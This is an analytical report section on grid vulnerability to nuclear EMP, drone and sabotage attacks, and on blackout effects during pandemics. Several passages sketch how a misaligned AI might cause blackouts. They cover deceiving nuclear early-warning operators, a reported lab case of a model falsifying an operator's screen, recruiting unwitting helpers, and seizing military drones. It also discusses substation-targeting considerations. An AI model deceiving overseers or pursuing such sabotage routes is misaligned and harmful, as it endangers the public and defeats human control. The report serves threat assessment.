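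The task force compared EPRI's result with the blackout of August 2003, which began when overgrown trees touched power lines in the northeastern United States and cut power to 50 million people. EPRI's simulated HEMP cut off only about 40% as much demand, or about 28,000 megawatts, slightly less than Spain and Portugal lost in 2025 after a much smaller disturbance. It would be surprising if a HEMP did less harm than trees touching power lines, because the N−1 rule does not prepare a grid for thousands of simultaneous relay failures.

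That is a good reason to expect a larger blackout than EPRI did, but not necessarily a longer one. The 2003 blackout ended within days. A blackout would last for months only if E1 and E3 destroyed a great deal of equipment, or damaged so many controls that crews could not restart the grid. The Commission never tested this on a whole system. It considered a full test of a modern power station impractical and relied on tests of individual components and expert judgement.

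Power Magazine reports that EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided that power companies had fitted protection against E1. But in November 2020 EPRI was still running trials of such protection at 19 American substations and had finished only one. EPRI also found that E1 would not immediately black out an interconnection, although it considered this finding inconclusive, partly because it did not know how damaged relays would behave. Horton did not want people to think EPRI had solved the problem. He told the EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a HEMP "would hit everything", not just the transmission system.

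Money and institutional loyalty complicate the dispute. The task force noted that power companies fund EPRI and may have to pay for any protection it recommends. The task force itself defended the Commission's research, and some Commission staff had spent their careers on the subject. In a filing to federal regulators, Mabee (2018) accused the electricity industry of spreading "false science". *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018), the EMP Commission's last executive report, describes itself as "necessarily limited" because the Commission could not finish everything Congress had asked for, although the Commission expressed confidence in what it did publish.

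### Newer research

Later work has not settled the question. In 2024 a team from US national laboratories, Texas A&M University and a federal power agency was building a computer model of what E1 and E3 would do to a whole interconnection. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), a paper on that model, says that the vulnerability of the US grid to HEMP "is not well known". It gives each component a probability of failure that depends on the voltage E1 induces, which is more realistic than assuming that every relay fails above a single threshold. *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* reports that E3 calculations sometimes fail to reach a solution because the disturbance is so large and the grid so complicated.

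Researchers have also started to fill the gaps EPRI left. ORNL, the Oak Ridge laboratory, has studied power stations and was especially concerned about hydroelectric plants because they are used in black starts. Its partners at the University of Tennessee examined inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid. A pulse can damage inverters, and grids have many more of them now than when the Commission wrote its main report.

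Most of the 2026 studies are about solar storms. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026) estimates that a rare solar storm could cause losses comparable to those from several major natural hazards, such as floods and earthquakes. The study's worst scenario was a combination of freezing rain and wind, though it treats that result as an upper limit. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) models a single state's grid and argues that national models are too coarse for deciding which equipment to protect.

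This research improves understanding of GIC but does not cover E1, the more uncertain part of a HEMP. Some campaigners also blur the difference between solar storms and HEMP. Secure the Grid Coalition's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) calls a prolonged blackout from solar weather "100% certain" and adds that E3 could damage transformers in the same way. Records of the 1989 storm do not support such certainty, and E3 ends much sooner than a solar storm.

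On present evidence, a HEMP over the United States would probably black out at least several states, and perhaps a whole interconnection. Most large transformers would probably survive E3 if relays disconnected them in time. The blackout could last many months, depending mainly on how badly E1 damages relays, power stations and communications, which nobody has measured on a working grid.

### Could an AI obtain a nuclear explosion?

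An AI system cannot produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) with software alone. It would need a nuclear weapon, which requires rare and heavily guarded materials, and a missile that could carry it high enough. Only a few states have both. North Korea publicized the idea in 2017, when its state news agency claimed that the country's new weapon could be detonated at high altitude.

Taking over a state's nuclear weapons would be much harder than breaking into a power company. Nuclear-armed states generally require people to authorise a launch and other people to carry it out. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, crews have to confirm that the order is genuine, and no one is supposed to handle a weapon alone. Many weapons also have locks that need a code. The networks that carry launch orders are separate from the internet, and some of the equipment is so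 old that it has little in common with the systems on which companies test AI models.

Malware can reach computers that have no internet connection, as Stuxnet did when it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Stuxnet had to interfere with machines that were already running, whereas an AI trying to launch a missile would also need several people to act. Success on AISI's simulated office networks is weak evidence that a model could get past these safeguards.

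The United States, Britain and France have also each committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans and not AI should make those decisions. These are political statements that outsiders cannot verify. Even if governments honour them, an AI might still influence a decision by giving false information to the person making it.

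This worries many analysts most. Nuclear command depends on satellites, radars and intelligence reports, and armed forces are interested in using AI to sort through the data. A leader who believes missiles are coming may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missile launches because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust an AI's assessments might find it harder to overrule a false one.

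A misaligned AI might cause such an error on purpose. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model falsified an operator's screen, but deceiving a government about a nuclear attack would be far harder, because early-warning centres compare satellite data with radar data and would look for other signs of war. An AI might be more likely to succeed by making a real crisis worse, for example with a cyberattack that one state blamed on another.

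Even then, the AI would probably not cause a HEMP. A leader who thought the country was under nuclear attack would be more likely to strike the enemy's forces and cities than to explode a weapon high above its power lines. The result would be a nuclear war, in which blackouts would be only part of the harm. To cause a blackout specifically, the AI would have to convince a government that a HEMP served the government's own interests. The most obvious argument would be that a HEMP might disable a rogue AI, which some researchers have suggested.

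The EMP Commission doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter failing states or groups that operate across borders, and that threat may not deter an AI either. But the AI would have to work through a government, which would expect retaliation for exploding a nuclear weapon above another country.

### Pulse devices without a nuclear weapon

Some devices can produce a damaging pulse without a nuclear explosion, usually as a burst of microwaves. An AI, or people working for it, could obtain one more easily than a nuclear weapon. These devices can imitate E1 in a small area but not E3, because they don't disturb the Earth's magnetic field.

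Portable electromagnetic devices can upset or damage unprotected electronics only within roughly metres to hundreds of metres, and large military ones perhaps within a few kilometres. The field weakens in proportion to distance, so equipment ten times further away receives a tenth of the field and a hundredth of the power. Walls and metal cabinets weaken it further.

Jamming a radio link takes much less power than damaging a circuit, so it can happen from further away. In November 1999, San Diego's water authority and its gas and electricity company could not operate important valves remotely. The *Critical National Infrastructures* report traces the problem to a ship's radar 25 miles offshore, which interfered with the wireless links of their SCADA systems. Technicians drove out and worked the valves by hand, and the water authority later complained that the interference could have led to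 a "catastrophic failure" of its aqueduct.

A transmission grid has far more sites than that, and many communicate by cable or optical fibre as well as radio. To black out a region with microwave devices, an attacker would have to get them close to many substations, and would face much the same practical problems as in an attack with explosives or drones.

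## How much of a grid can drones and other physical attacks disable?

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones since October 2022. It has damaged or destroyed most of the country's generating capacity and at times left people with electricity for only a couple of hours a day, but the grid has kept running. In countries at peace, a few people using guns or fire have cut off tens of thousands of customers for days, though each outage stayed within one county or part of one city. A misaligned AI could plan attacks like these and perhaps steer the drones, but it would need people or robots to get the weapons and put them in place.

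### Ukraine's grid since 2022

In the first winter, Russia aimed mostly at high-voltage substations, according to Green Deal Ukraina, a Ukrainian energy think tank. It came closest to shutting down the whole grid on 23 November 2022, when about 70 missiles caused so much disruption that every nuclear power station under Ukrainian control disconnected. Most consumers lost power. Operators reconnected the nuclear stations within about two days.

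Russia later attacked power stations more heavily. Before 2022 Ukraine had about 38 GW of dispatchable capacity (power stations whose output operators can adjust as needed). The International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) puts the loss in the first year of the war at 19 GW, some of it in territory that Russia occupied. After more attacks in spring 2024, only 12 GW was left. Ukraine repaired some power stations and built others, and expected to have 17.6 GW for the winter of 2025–26.

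The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far for Ukraine's grid. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in March that Russia had damaged more than 9 GW of capacity since October and that crews had partly restored 3.5 GW of it. The Polish research institute OSW estimated that the damaged capacity was over half of what had been available before the winter. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) adds that the strikes affected almost every non-nuclear power station.

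Ukrainian households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, more than five hours a day on average, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*. By January 2026 some areas had no power for 17 hours a day or more, because the country needed 18 GW and could supply only about 11. The authorities rationed electricity through rolling cuts, and at the worst times people had it for only a couple of hours a day, according to UN in Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026).

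In total, this is more disruption than in van der Merwe's scenario of a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States, which involved 700 million person-days without power. If the 1,951 hours are an average for about 30 million people, the Ukrainian total for 2025 is:

30 million people × 1,951 hours / 24 = 2.4 billion person-days

Physical attacks can therefore cause disruption on a catastrophic scale. But the Ukrainian total built up over a year, mostly in cuts of several hours. People could charge batteries and pump water between cuts, which they could not do in a week-long blackout. Russia also needed a very large number of weapons. The IEA, citing the energy ministry, counts 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones.

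The system as a whole did not collapse that winter. On 31 January a cascading failure cut power in seven Ukrainian regions and in Moldova, but by mid-March some days had no restrictions. Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues (2026) warned in *Lessons from last winter* that the system was still highly vulnerable.

Ukraine had several advantages that another country might lack. It inherited plenty of spare generating capacity and a well-connected transmission network from the Soviet Union. Its neighbours supplied about a fifth of its electricity during the winter. Russia has avoided directly bombing the nuclear power stations, which provide about half of the remaining capacity. The war has also reduced demand by closing many factories. But Russia has used its knowledge of the Soviet-era grid to target the substations whose loss would do the most harm.

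### The attacks of autumn 2026

Russia stepped up the strikes again before the next winter. In October 2026 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the campaign involved war crimes and crimes against humanity. It also found that the waves of attacks had become more frequent and intense over the years and had spread across more of the country (summarised in UN in Ukraine, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure*, 2026).

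On 3 November Russia launched 289 drones, 17 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles at Ukraine. The attack hit energy facilities in ten regions and stopped generation at three power stations belonging to DTEK, the country's largest private energy company. Vitalii Zaichenko, the head of the transmission grid operator Ukrenergo, said it included one of the largest waves of ballistic missiles aimed at critical infrastructure. Culverwell (2026) reported both the figures and his comment in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*. Ten days later Ukrenergo was keeping parts of the country without power all day (Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*). Almost 700,000 families had no electricity on 14 November, and *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that repairs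 there were taking four days.

DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households during November, its highest monthly total of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). Many households must have lost power repeatedly and been counted each time it was restored, because nearly 4 million of the restorations were in the Odesa region, where only about 2.4 million people lived before the war. Since DTEK keeps restoring power, Russia has had to keep attacking to sustain the outages.

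### What drones did and what missiles did

Russia uses far more drones than missiles. Between 1 January and 24 February 2026, it aimed more than 7,000 drones and 300 missiles at Ukrenergo's facilities, according to OSW. That is about 23 drones per missile, and about 130 weapons a day against one company. OSW's count may include drones sent at several targets at once, since The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's attacks push Ukraine's energy system to the brink* counts 4,442 drones and 135 missiles across the whole country in January.

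A missile does more damage than a drone. OSW found that drones generally carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and that crews can usually repair the damage within about half a day. Missiles carry much more explosive, and ballistic missiles are hard to intercept. bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* claims that one direct hit from a ballistic missile can flatten an entire power station. That is probably exaggerated for a large station with several separate generating units.

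It matters less when many drones hit the same place. In September 2025, 19 drones severely damaged a thermal power station that Ukraine had recently rebuilt. IEA official Gebhardt (2026) attributed the escalation in the war's fourth winter mainly to drones. OSW also made its assessment in April 2026, before the autumn attacks in which Russia used faster, jet-powered drones alongside the older propeller-driven ones. On the night of 4 December, Russia launched 71 drones. UNN's *Russia launched massive attack on energy infrastructure and struck logistics facilities* (2026) reports that drones hit a power generation facility and high-voltage substations, and that parts of four regions lost power.

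Russia usually launches drones and missiles together, so nobody can say exactly how much of the blackouts each has caused. Drones also help missiles get through by using up the defenders' ammunition. On the available evidence, drones alone can cause outages across several regions, but missiles have probably done more of the damage that takes months to repair.

Ukraine shoots down most of the drones. A country at peace would have few air defences around its substations, so the same number of drones would do more damage there, at least in the first attack. This is the main reason not to assume that disabling another grid would take as many drones as the Ukrainian figures suggest.

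The 2026 war in the Middle East showed that drones can reach well-funded energy companies' sites, but it provided little evidence about what they would do to a power grid. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, lists Iranian drone strikes on oil refineries in Saudi Arabia, gas facilities in Qatar and fuel terminals in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### Attacks by a few people

Small groups have attacked grids in the United States and Germany without military equipment. In April 2013, unknown attackers shot at the Metcalf transmission substation in California. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. Arsonists attacked power lines in Berlin in September 2025 and January 2026, and far-left groups claimed responsibility. The IEA cites the January attacks on Germany's grid as evidence that energy infrastructure is exposed to sabotage even in peacetime.

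| Attack | Damage | Customers who lost power | Time until full supply returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | 17 transformers | Very few | The substation was out of service for 27 days |
| Moore County, 2022 | Two substations | About 45,000 | About 4 days |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Two pylons carrying cables | About 50,000 | About 2.5 days |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Cables on a bridge | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 4 days |

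The attack at Metcalf did the most damage to equipment, costing more than $15 million, but hardly affected customers because operators rerouted power through other parts of the transmission network. In Moore County and Berlin, the attackers damaged equipment that supplied a particular area and had no adequate substitute. The number of people who lose power depends both on how much equipment an attacker destroys and on whether electricity can reach them by another route.

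A medical examiner in North Carolina ruled the death of an 87-year-old woman during one of these local outages a homicide, because her oxygen machine had stopped when the power failed. If all 45,000 customers in Moore County had been without power for the full four days, the total would have been 180,000 customer-days, about three times the upper estimate for the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine. A few people with guns may therefore have caused more disruption than one of the world's most experienced hacking groups. But the disruption was thousands of times smaller than in van der Merwe's scenario, and it didn't cause any other part of the US grid to fail.

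Drones have so far done even less to the American grid. In 2015 a drone flew into a power line in West Hollywood, California, apparently by accident, and about 650 customers lost power for a few hours. In July 2020 somebody flew a modified drone towards a substation in Pennsylvania. It crashed on a nearby building without causing an outage, and investigators did not identify the operator. US agencies later called this the first known case of someone probably using a modified drone to target energy infrastructure in the country.

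In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee whom prosecutors accused of planning to attack a substation with a drone carrying explosives. He had looked for accomplices, and the people who offered to help him were working for the FBI. The case shows how needing help can expose an attacker, but it provides little evidence about what the drone would have done to the substation.

### Why physical damage lasts longer

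Workers ended the cyber blackouts in Ukraine by closing circuit breakers manually, but if an explosion or fire wrecks a transformer, they have to make the site safe, then find, transport, install and test a replacement. Russia sometimes strikes the same site again after repair crews have arrived.

The length of each repair affects how much damage builds up. If attacks and repairs continue at a steady rate:

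sites out of service = sites damaged per week × average repair time in weeks

Suppose an attacker damages five sites a week. If each repair takes 12 hours, or 0.07 weeks, less than one site is out of service on average. If each takes ten weeks, the number eventually rises to 50. This is why drone strikes may cause frequent outages but no lasting shortage of power if crews can repair the damage overnight, while a smaller number of missile strikes, whose damage takes longer to repair, can leave a country short of power all winter.

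Physical attackers don't have to work out how to destroy equipment by computer, which Sandworm may have tried to do in Kyiv. But they have to bring a weapon to every site, whereas hackers may be able to reuse the same malware at several.

### The dispute over a coordinated attack

All of the peacetime attacks above hit one or two places. An unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, examined what would happen if attackers disabled several important substations at once. In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the study's finding that losing a small number of substations on a hot summer day could black out most of the country, possibly for a long time.

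FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, condemned the newspaper for publishing sensitive information. The Energy Department's inspector general later concluded that the government should have classified at least some of the material. Some people in the power industry disputed the result. FERC never published the study, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

The claim that the grid would collapse is plausible. Losing several substations at once goes beyond what the N−1 rule covers, and the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in 2025 after a much smaller initial loss. In November 2022, strikes on Ukraine's transmission network also disconnected power stations that had not been hit.

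The evidence that the blackout would last a long time is weaker. Simulations of power flow after an attack can show which lines would overload, but not how many transformers engineers could repair or how quickly they could route power around the damage. Ukraine restored most of its electricity supply within days of its grid's near-collapse in 2022, despite further attacks. The United States might take longer if attackers destroyed many large transformers and the country had too few spares.

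Russia knows Ukraine's grid well and can strike many sites in one night, yet it has rarely caused a collapse and has never caused a lasting one. This suggests that a coordinated attack is harder in practice than in a computer model. It doesn't refute the FERC study, however, because Ukraine's air defences stop many weapons and its grid operators expect to be attacked.

### What an AI would need

An AI system could do much of the planning for a physical attack. It could study public information about a grid and coordinate many drones, and it might raise money through fraud or ordinary online work. Finding out which substations matter most on a given day would be harder because grid companies keep much of that information secret, though an AI that could break into their networks might steal it.

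Software can also increasingly fly the drones. By 2025 both Russia and Ukraine were using drones that could navigate without satellite signals or continue towards a chosen target after losing contact with their pilot. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported that year that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In most systems that armed forces have described publicly, a person still chooses the target. But substations don't move or hide, so they are easier for software to target than vehicles on a battlefield. The need to fly the drones probably wouldn't stop a misaligned AI.

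The other requirements are physical:

- **Drones.** Russia launched almost 6,900 drones in September 2025 alone, which took factories, imported parts and a large workforce. An AI could order small numbers online, but somebody would have to receive and prepare them.
- **Explosives.** Governments restrict and track them, and police look for people trying to buy or make them.
- **Launch sites.** Small drones have a short range, so someone has to take them close to each target. Long-range drones need more space and equipment, and air defences may see them coming.
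- **Replacements.** Keeping a region dark for weeks would probably take repeated attacks, and after the first one the police and the army would be looking for whoever was responsible.

An AI would need people or robots for all of these physical attacks. Today's robots work best in places people have set up for them, such as factories and warehouses. The robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory, for example, was part of a workplace that humans had built. No publicly known group of robots could collect explosives, arm drones and drive them to launch sites without human help.

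An AI could more realistically use human helpers, who need not know whom they are working for. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries. The drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. So a hidden organiser can bring drones close to well-guarded targets, but the security service needed more than 18 months to prepare the attack, and its own staff handled the weapons and piloted the drones.

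Online recruitment is cheaper and less reliable. In 2025 a London court convicted several men over a 2024 arson attack on a warehouse that sent supplies to Ukraine. Their organiser had taken instructions from Russia's Wagner Group through a messaging app. An AI could send such messages and look for people who already want to attack the grid, as some American extremists do. It could probably cause attacks as large as those in Moore County or Berlin this way. To black out a whole region, it would have to recruit many people, supply them and get them to act at the same time, and any of them might back out, make a mistake or turn out to be an informer.

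An AI could avoid most of these problems if it gained control of weapons an army already had. Armed forces now own many drones and increasingly connect them to shared software. Soldiers still have to fuel the long-range drones, arm them and place them on launchers, and might notice orders to attack their own country's grid. An AI would have to deceive fewer people as armed forces automate more of this work.

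## Would long blackouts cripple a pandemic response?

A blackout lasting weeks would make a pandemic much harder to fight. Hospitals, laboratories and water works need electricity, and most store only enough fuel or battery power to last hours or days. The number of extra deaths is less certain. Past blackouts have killed far fewer people than the most alarming forecasts predict, and some of the most useful measures against a disease need very little electricity.

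Small Wars Journal (2026) groups AI-enabled cyberattacks with engineered pandemics and drone strikes on infrastructure, as disruptions for which the United States should prepare. Some people go further and argue that a blackout and a pandemic would make each other worse:

1. To slow a pandemic and treat the sick, a country needs hospitals, laboratories, refrigeration, drug and vaccine factories, clean water and communications.
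2. All of these need electricity.
3. Their backup supplies last only days.
4. A long outage during an outbreak would therefore multiply the number of deaths.

Some services on this list depend on the grid more than others. A small generator can power a machine that tests samples for a virus, but a vaccine factory needs filtered air and steady temperatures day and night. A power cut can spoil a batch that took weeks to make. Disruption at one factory can also affect hospitals far away. After Hurricane Maria cut off Puerto Rico's power in September 2017, disruption at a manufacturer's plants on the island led to a shortage of saline bags in hospitals across the mainland United States. If a blackout covered only one region, factories elsewhere could make up some of the loss.

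### How long backup power lasts

American hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside help. The figure comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them. The commission doesn't require hospitals to store four days of fuel, because their plans can include closing some services or moving patients out.

| Service | Typical backup |
|---|---|
| US hospitals | Diesel generators, with plans that cover 96 hours |
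| Mobile phone masts | Batteries for a few hours, and generators at some sites |
| Water works | Often about a day's supply of treated water in tanks, and generators at many plants |
| Vaccine refrigerators | A few hours for a household model, at least 20 hours for ice-lined models that meet World Health Organization (WHO) standards, and about three days for solar ones |

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US telecoms regulator ordered companies to keep eight hours of backup power at their masts, but the rule never took effect. California now requires 72 hours in areas at high risk of wildfire.

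A hospital can run for much longer than four days if somebody keeps refuelling its generators. A 1-megawatt diesel generator at full load burns about 265 litres an hour, so in 96 hours it uses:

265 × 96 = about 25,000 litres

That is most of a road tanker's load. In van der Merwe's scenario, where 100 million Americans lose power for a week, the blacked-out region would contain roughly 1,800 hospitals. If each needed 1 megawatt, together they would use about 450 tanker loads a day, a small share of the diesel such a region normally burns. Delivering it would be the hard part, because fuel depots need electricity to run their pumps, drivers have to be well enough to work, and somebody has to direct the lorries while many phones are dead. The claim that backup lasts only days is therefore true of stored fuel, but a hospital's backup power would run out that soon only if deliveries stopped.

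### What past blackouts did to people's health

New York City lost power for up to 29 hours in August 2003. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the city's records from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather and seasonal trends. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total. The paper found no sign that the blackout had mainly hastened the deaths of people who had only days to live, since the risk of dying stayed slightly high for the rest of the month rather than falling.

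*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists likely reasons for the deaths, including stopped lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Prezant, Clair and colleagues, in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, found that more people went to hospital because their breathing devices failed. Such failures would be a serious problem in a respiratory pandemic, when hospitals might already be full. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

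The blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025 had a smaller effect. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week if the power had stayed on. In Spain they estimated 167 extra deaths (95% credible interval 28 to 300) over the day of the blackout and the next two days, compared with an official count of seven. Most of the increase was among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear increase in Portugal. They also found none in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days early.

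*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave the first Spanish estimate, which was similar at 147, but its range included zero. The blackout lasted about ten hours, but the study reports that it stopped civil registries from sending death notifications to the national monitoring system for a few days. Health officials use that system to spot epidemics, so they lacked up-to-date figures during that time.

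Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria lasted months in some places. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Two later studies put the number much higher:

- George Washington University, which the Puerto Rican government commissioned, estimated 2,975 extra deaths between September 2017 and February 2018. Its researchers used death registrations and allowed for the many people who had left the island.
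- A team led by Harvard researchers surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of December 2017, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498.

The Harvard range is so wide because the survey found only 38 deaths after the hurricane, which the team had to scale up to the whole population. The other estimate falls well within this range, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but the registration study is more precise. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a later review of all the estimates, which suggested 3,000 to 3,500 deaths after allowing for people who had left. The official count was so low because it included only deaths that doctors had certified as related to the hurricane.

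It is harder to say how many of these deaths the blackout caused, since the hurricane also blocked roads and destroyed homes. The same problem affects the figures from Texas, where more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power during a freeze in February 2021. The state counted 246 deaths, most from hypothermia, and a BuzzFeed News analysis estimated about 700.

Studies of nursing homes come closer to isolating the effect of the power cut, because they compare homes that went through the same storm. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 homes reported losing power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that these losses raised the homes' mortality rate by about 0.13 percentage points. After Hurricane Irma in Florida, residents of homes that lost power were roughly 25% more likely to die within a week, according to *Association of Power Outage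 With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

Dividing the time people spent without power by the number of extra deaths gives a rough comparison of three of the blackouts. The Puerto Rican figure is based on the Harvard survey's finding that households went without electricity for 84 days on average.

| Blackout | Time without power | Extra deaths | Person-days per extra death |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million people, up to 29 hours | 90 | 107,000 |
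| Spain, 2025 | 45 million people, about 10 hours | 167 | 112,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million people, 84 days on average | 2,975 | 93,000 |

The three results are close partly by luck, given how uncertain the death estimates are. Still, about one extra death per 100,000 person-days is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, van der Merwe's scenario of 700 million person-days would cause about 7,000 deaths, while COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. A week-long blackout could therefore cause deaths on the scale of a pandemic only by making a pandemic worse.

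### Hospitals in Ukraine

Ukraine's hospitals have coped with repeated outages since October 2022. *Health Care in the Dark* (al-Nahhas, Green and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 2,261 health workers, conducted between July and September 2024. Of these, 92% said attacks on energy infrastructure had caused power cuts where they worked, and 66% said the cuts had affected medical procedures. Respondents also reported communications failures (36%), water supply failures (22%) and spoiled medicines (14%). Failures of life-support equipment were much rarer, at 1.8%. There were also 20 reports of deaths.

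The survey was not a random sample, and workers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer it. Several workers may have reported the same death. Still, the pattern suggests that hospitals kept the most urgent equipment running and lost other services first. al-Nahhas and colleagues describe the health system as relatively resilient, with care still reaching people in most government-controlled territory.

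However, backup systems are far from complete. According to hmh.news' *WHO counted how many hospitals in Ukraine survived the war* (2026), 49% of working health facilities have a generator and almost 29% lack proper water tanks. Health Cluster's *Ukraine* (2026) reports that power cuts suspended some hospital services in January 2026. Because the power usually came back between cuts, Ukraine's experience is a better guide to the effects of rationed electricity than to those of weeks without power.

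### Outbreaks during power cuts

Power cuts helped spread a cholera epidemic in Sudan. In spring 2025, during the civil war, drones attacked power plants in Khartoum State. Water treatment stations lost electricity, and many families collected dirty water instead. Reported cholera cases rose from 90 a day to 815 a day between 15 and 25 May, according to UNICEF's *Over 1 million children at risk as cholera spreads* (2025). Something similar happened in White Nile State that February, when a missile hit a power plant and the water pumps stopped. UNICEF describes people there buying unsafe water from donkey carts.

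Power cuts were only one cause of Khartoum's cholera outbreak. DG ECHO's *Sudan* (2025) attributes the failure of 80% of the city's water systems to attacks on the power supply, but also links the outbreak to large numbers of people returning there. In Doctors Without Borders' *Sudan* (2025), medical coordinator Slaymen Ammar says fighting had damaged health centres and driven away staff. Cholera spreads through contaminated water, so losing the pumps directly exposed people to it. A power cut would affect influenza and COVID-19 less directly, because they spread mainly through the air.

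Texas lost power during such a pandemic in February 2021, when a freeze hit while the state was vaccinating people against COVID-19. A Harris County public health building holding more than 8,000 vaccine doses lost power, and then its backup generator failed. Officials rushed thousands of the doses to hospitals, a jail and a university before they could spoil. The storm also delayed other vaccinations and closed test sites. But infections in Texas were already falling before the storm, and reported cases were lower a month later. This is mildly reassuring about an outage of a few days while an epidemic is shrinking, but it is weak evidence about a longer one while an epidemic is growing.

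### What a week's delay could do

In the early stage of an epidemic, infections can double at regular intervals. If nothing slows the disease down, the number after a delay is:

infections after the delay = infections now × 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose infections double every three days, as COVID-19 infections did in many places in March 2020 and reported cholera cases did in Khartoum. If a blackout delayed the response by a week, infections would grow about fivefold (2^(7/3)) in that time, so an outbreak of 1,000 infections would reach about 5,000 before the response started. If infections doubled every week instead, it would reach only 2,000.

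This calculation assumes that the response would have stopped the growth immediately and that the blackout prevents the whole response. A power cut might close laboratories while people kept wearing masks and avoiding the sick. Five times as many infections on one date also doesn't necessarily mean five times as many deaths overall. If the country later controls the disease, the final toll could well be several times higher. If it would have failed to control the disease anyway, most of the same people would catch it, and the delay would matter mainly through its effect on hospitals and on how many people could be vaccinated before catching it.

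Blackouts also change how often people meet. Schools, offices and public transport close, which slows a disease that spreads through the air. But people may also crowd into shelters or relatives' homes, or queue for water. Those who leave the area may carry the disease to new places. According to WHO, an estimated 600,000 people left Kyiv after their heating failed. If staying at home lengthened the doubling time from three days to five, infections would grow by a factor of 2.6 in a week. If crowding shortened it to two days, they would grow by a factor of 11. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger in a long blackout, but it probably depends on the weather and on whether people can stay in their homes.

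### When the grid's own staff fall ill

A pandemic could also cause or prolong a blackout, because grids depend on small groups of specialists. Suppose a control room needs six operators at all times. That is 1,008 hours a week, or about 25 people working 40 hours each. If 30% of them were ill, the rest would have to work 57 hours a week. If 60% were ill, they would have to work 100 hours, which nobody could keep up for long. Companies can't easily hire replacements, because new operators need months of training on the particular grid.

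During COVID-19, grid operators dealt with this by isolating their control rooms. In March 2020 the company that runs New York State's grid asked for volunteers to live at its control centres, and more than 30 people stayed there for weeks. Other companies divided their operators into teams that never met, or used a spare control room, so that one infection could not spread to everyone.

Repair crews are harder to isolate because they travel and work close together. American power companies still sent thousands of workers to Louisiana after Hurricane Laura in August 2020. COVID-19 is not known to have caused any major blackout by making too many grid workers ill.

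A deadlier disease would make it harder to keep the grid running than COVID-19 did. COVID-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected in most countries, and working-age people were at much lower risk than the old. If a disease killed a large share of healthy adults, grid workers might stay at home to protect their families. The power would probably not fail at once, because a grid can run for some time with little maintenance, but each fault would take longer to repair. If a blackout were already under way, sickness among repair crews would slow the restoration, and hospitals would need fuel deliveries for longer.

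### Would 90% of Americans die?

The most extreme estimate of a long blackout's effects is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of a HEMP. The figure comes from the novel *One Second After*, which was still unpublished when Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described it at a hearing in July 2008 (published as House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). Bartlett asked William Graham, the chair of the EMP Commission, whether the novel's death toll was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that there was no experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, and suggested that about 30 million could survive in a mainly rural economy.

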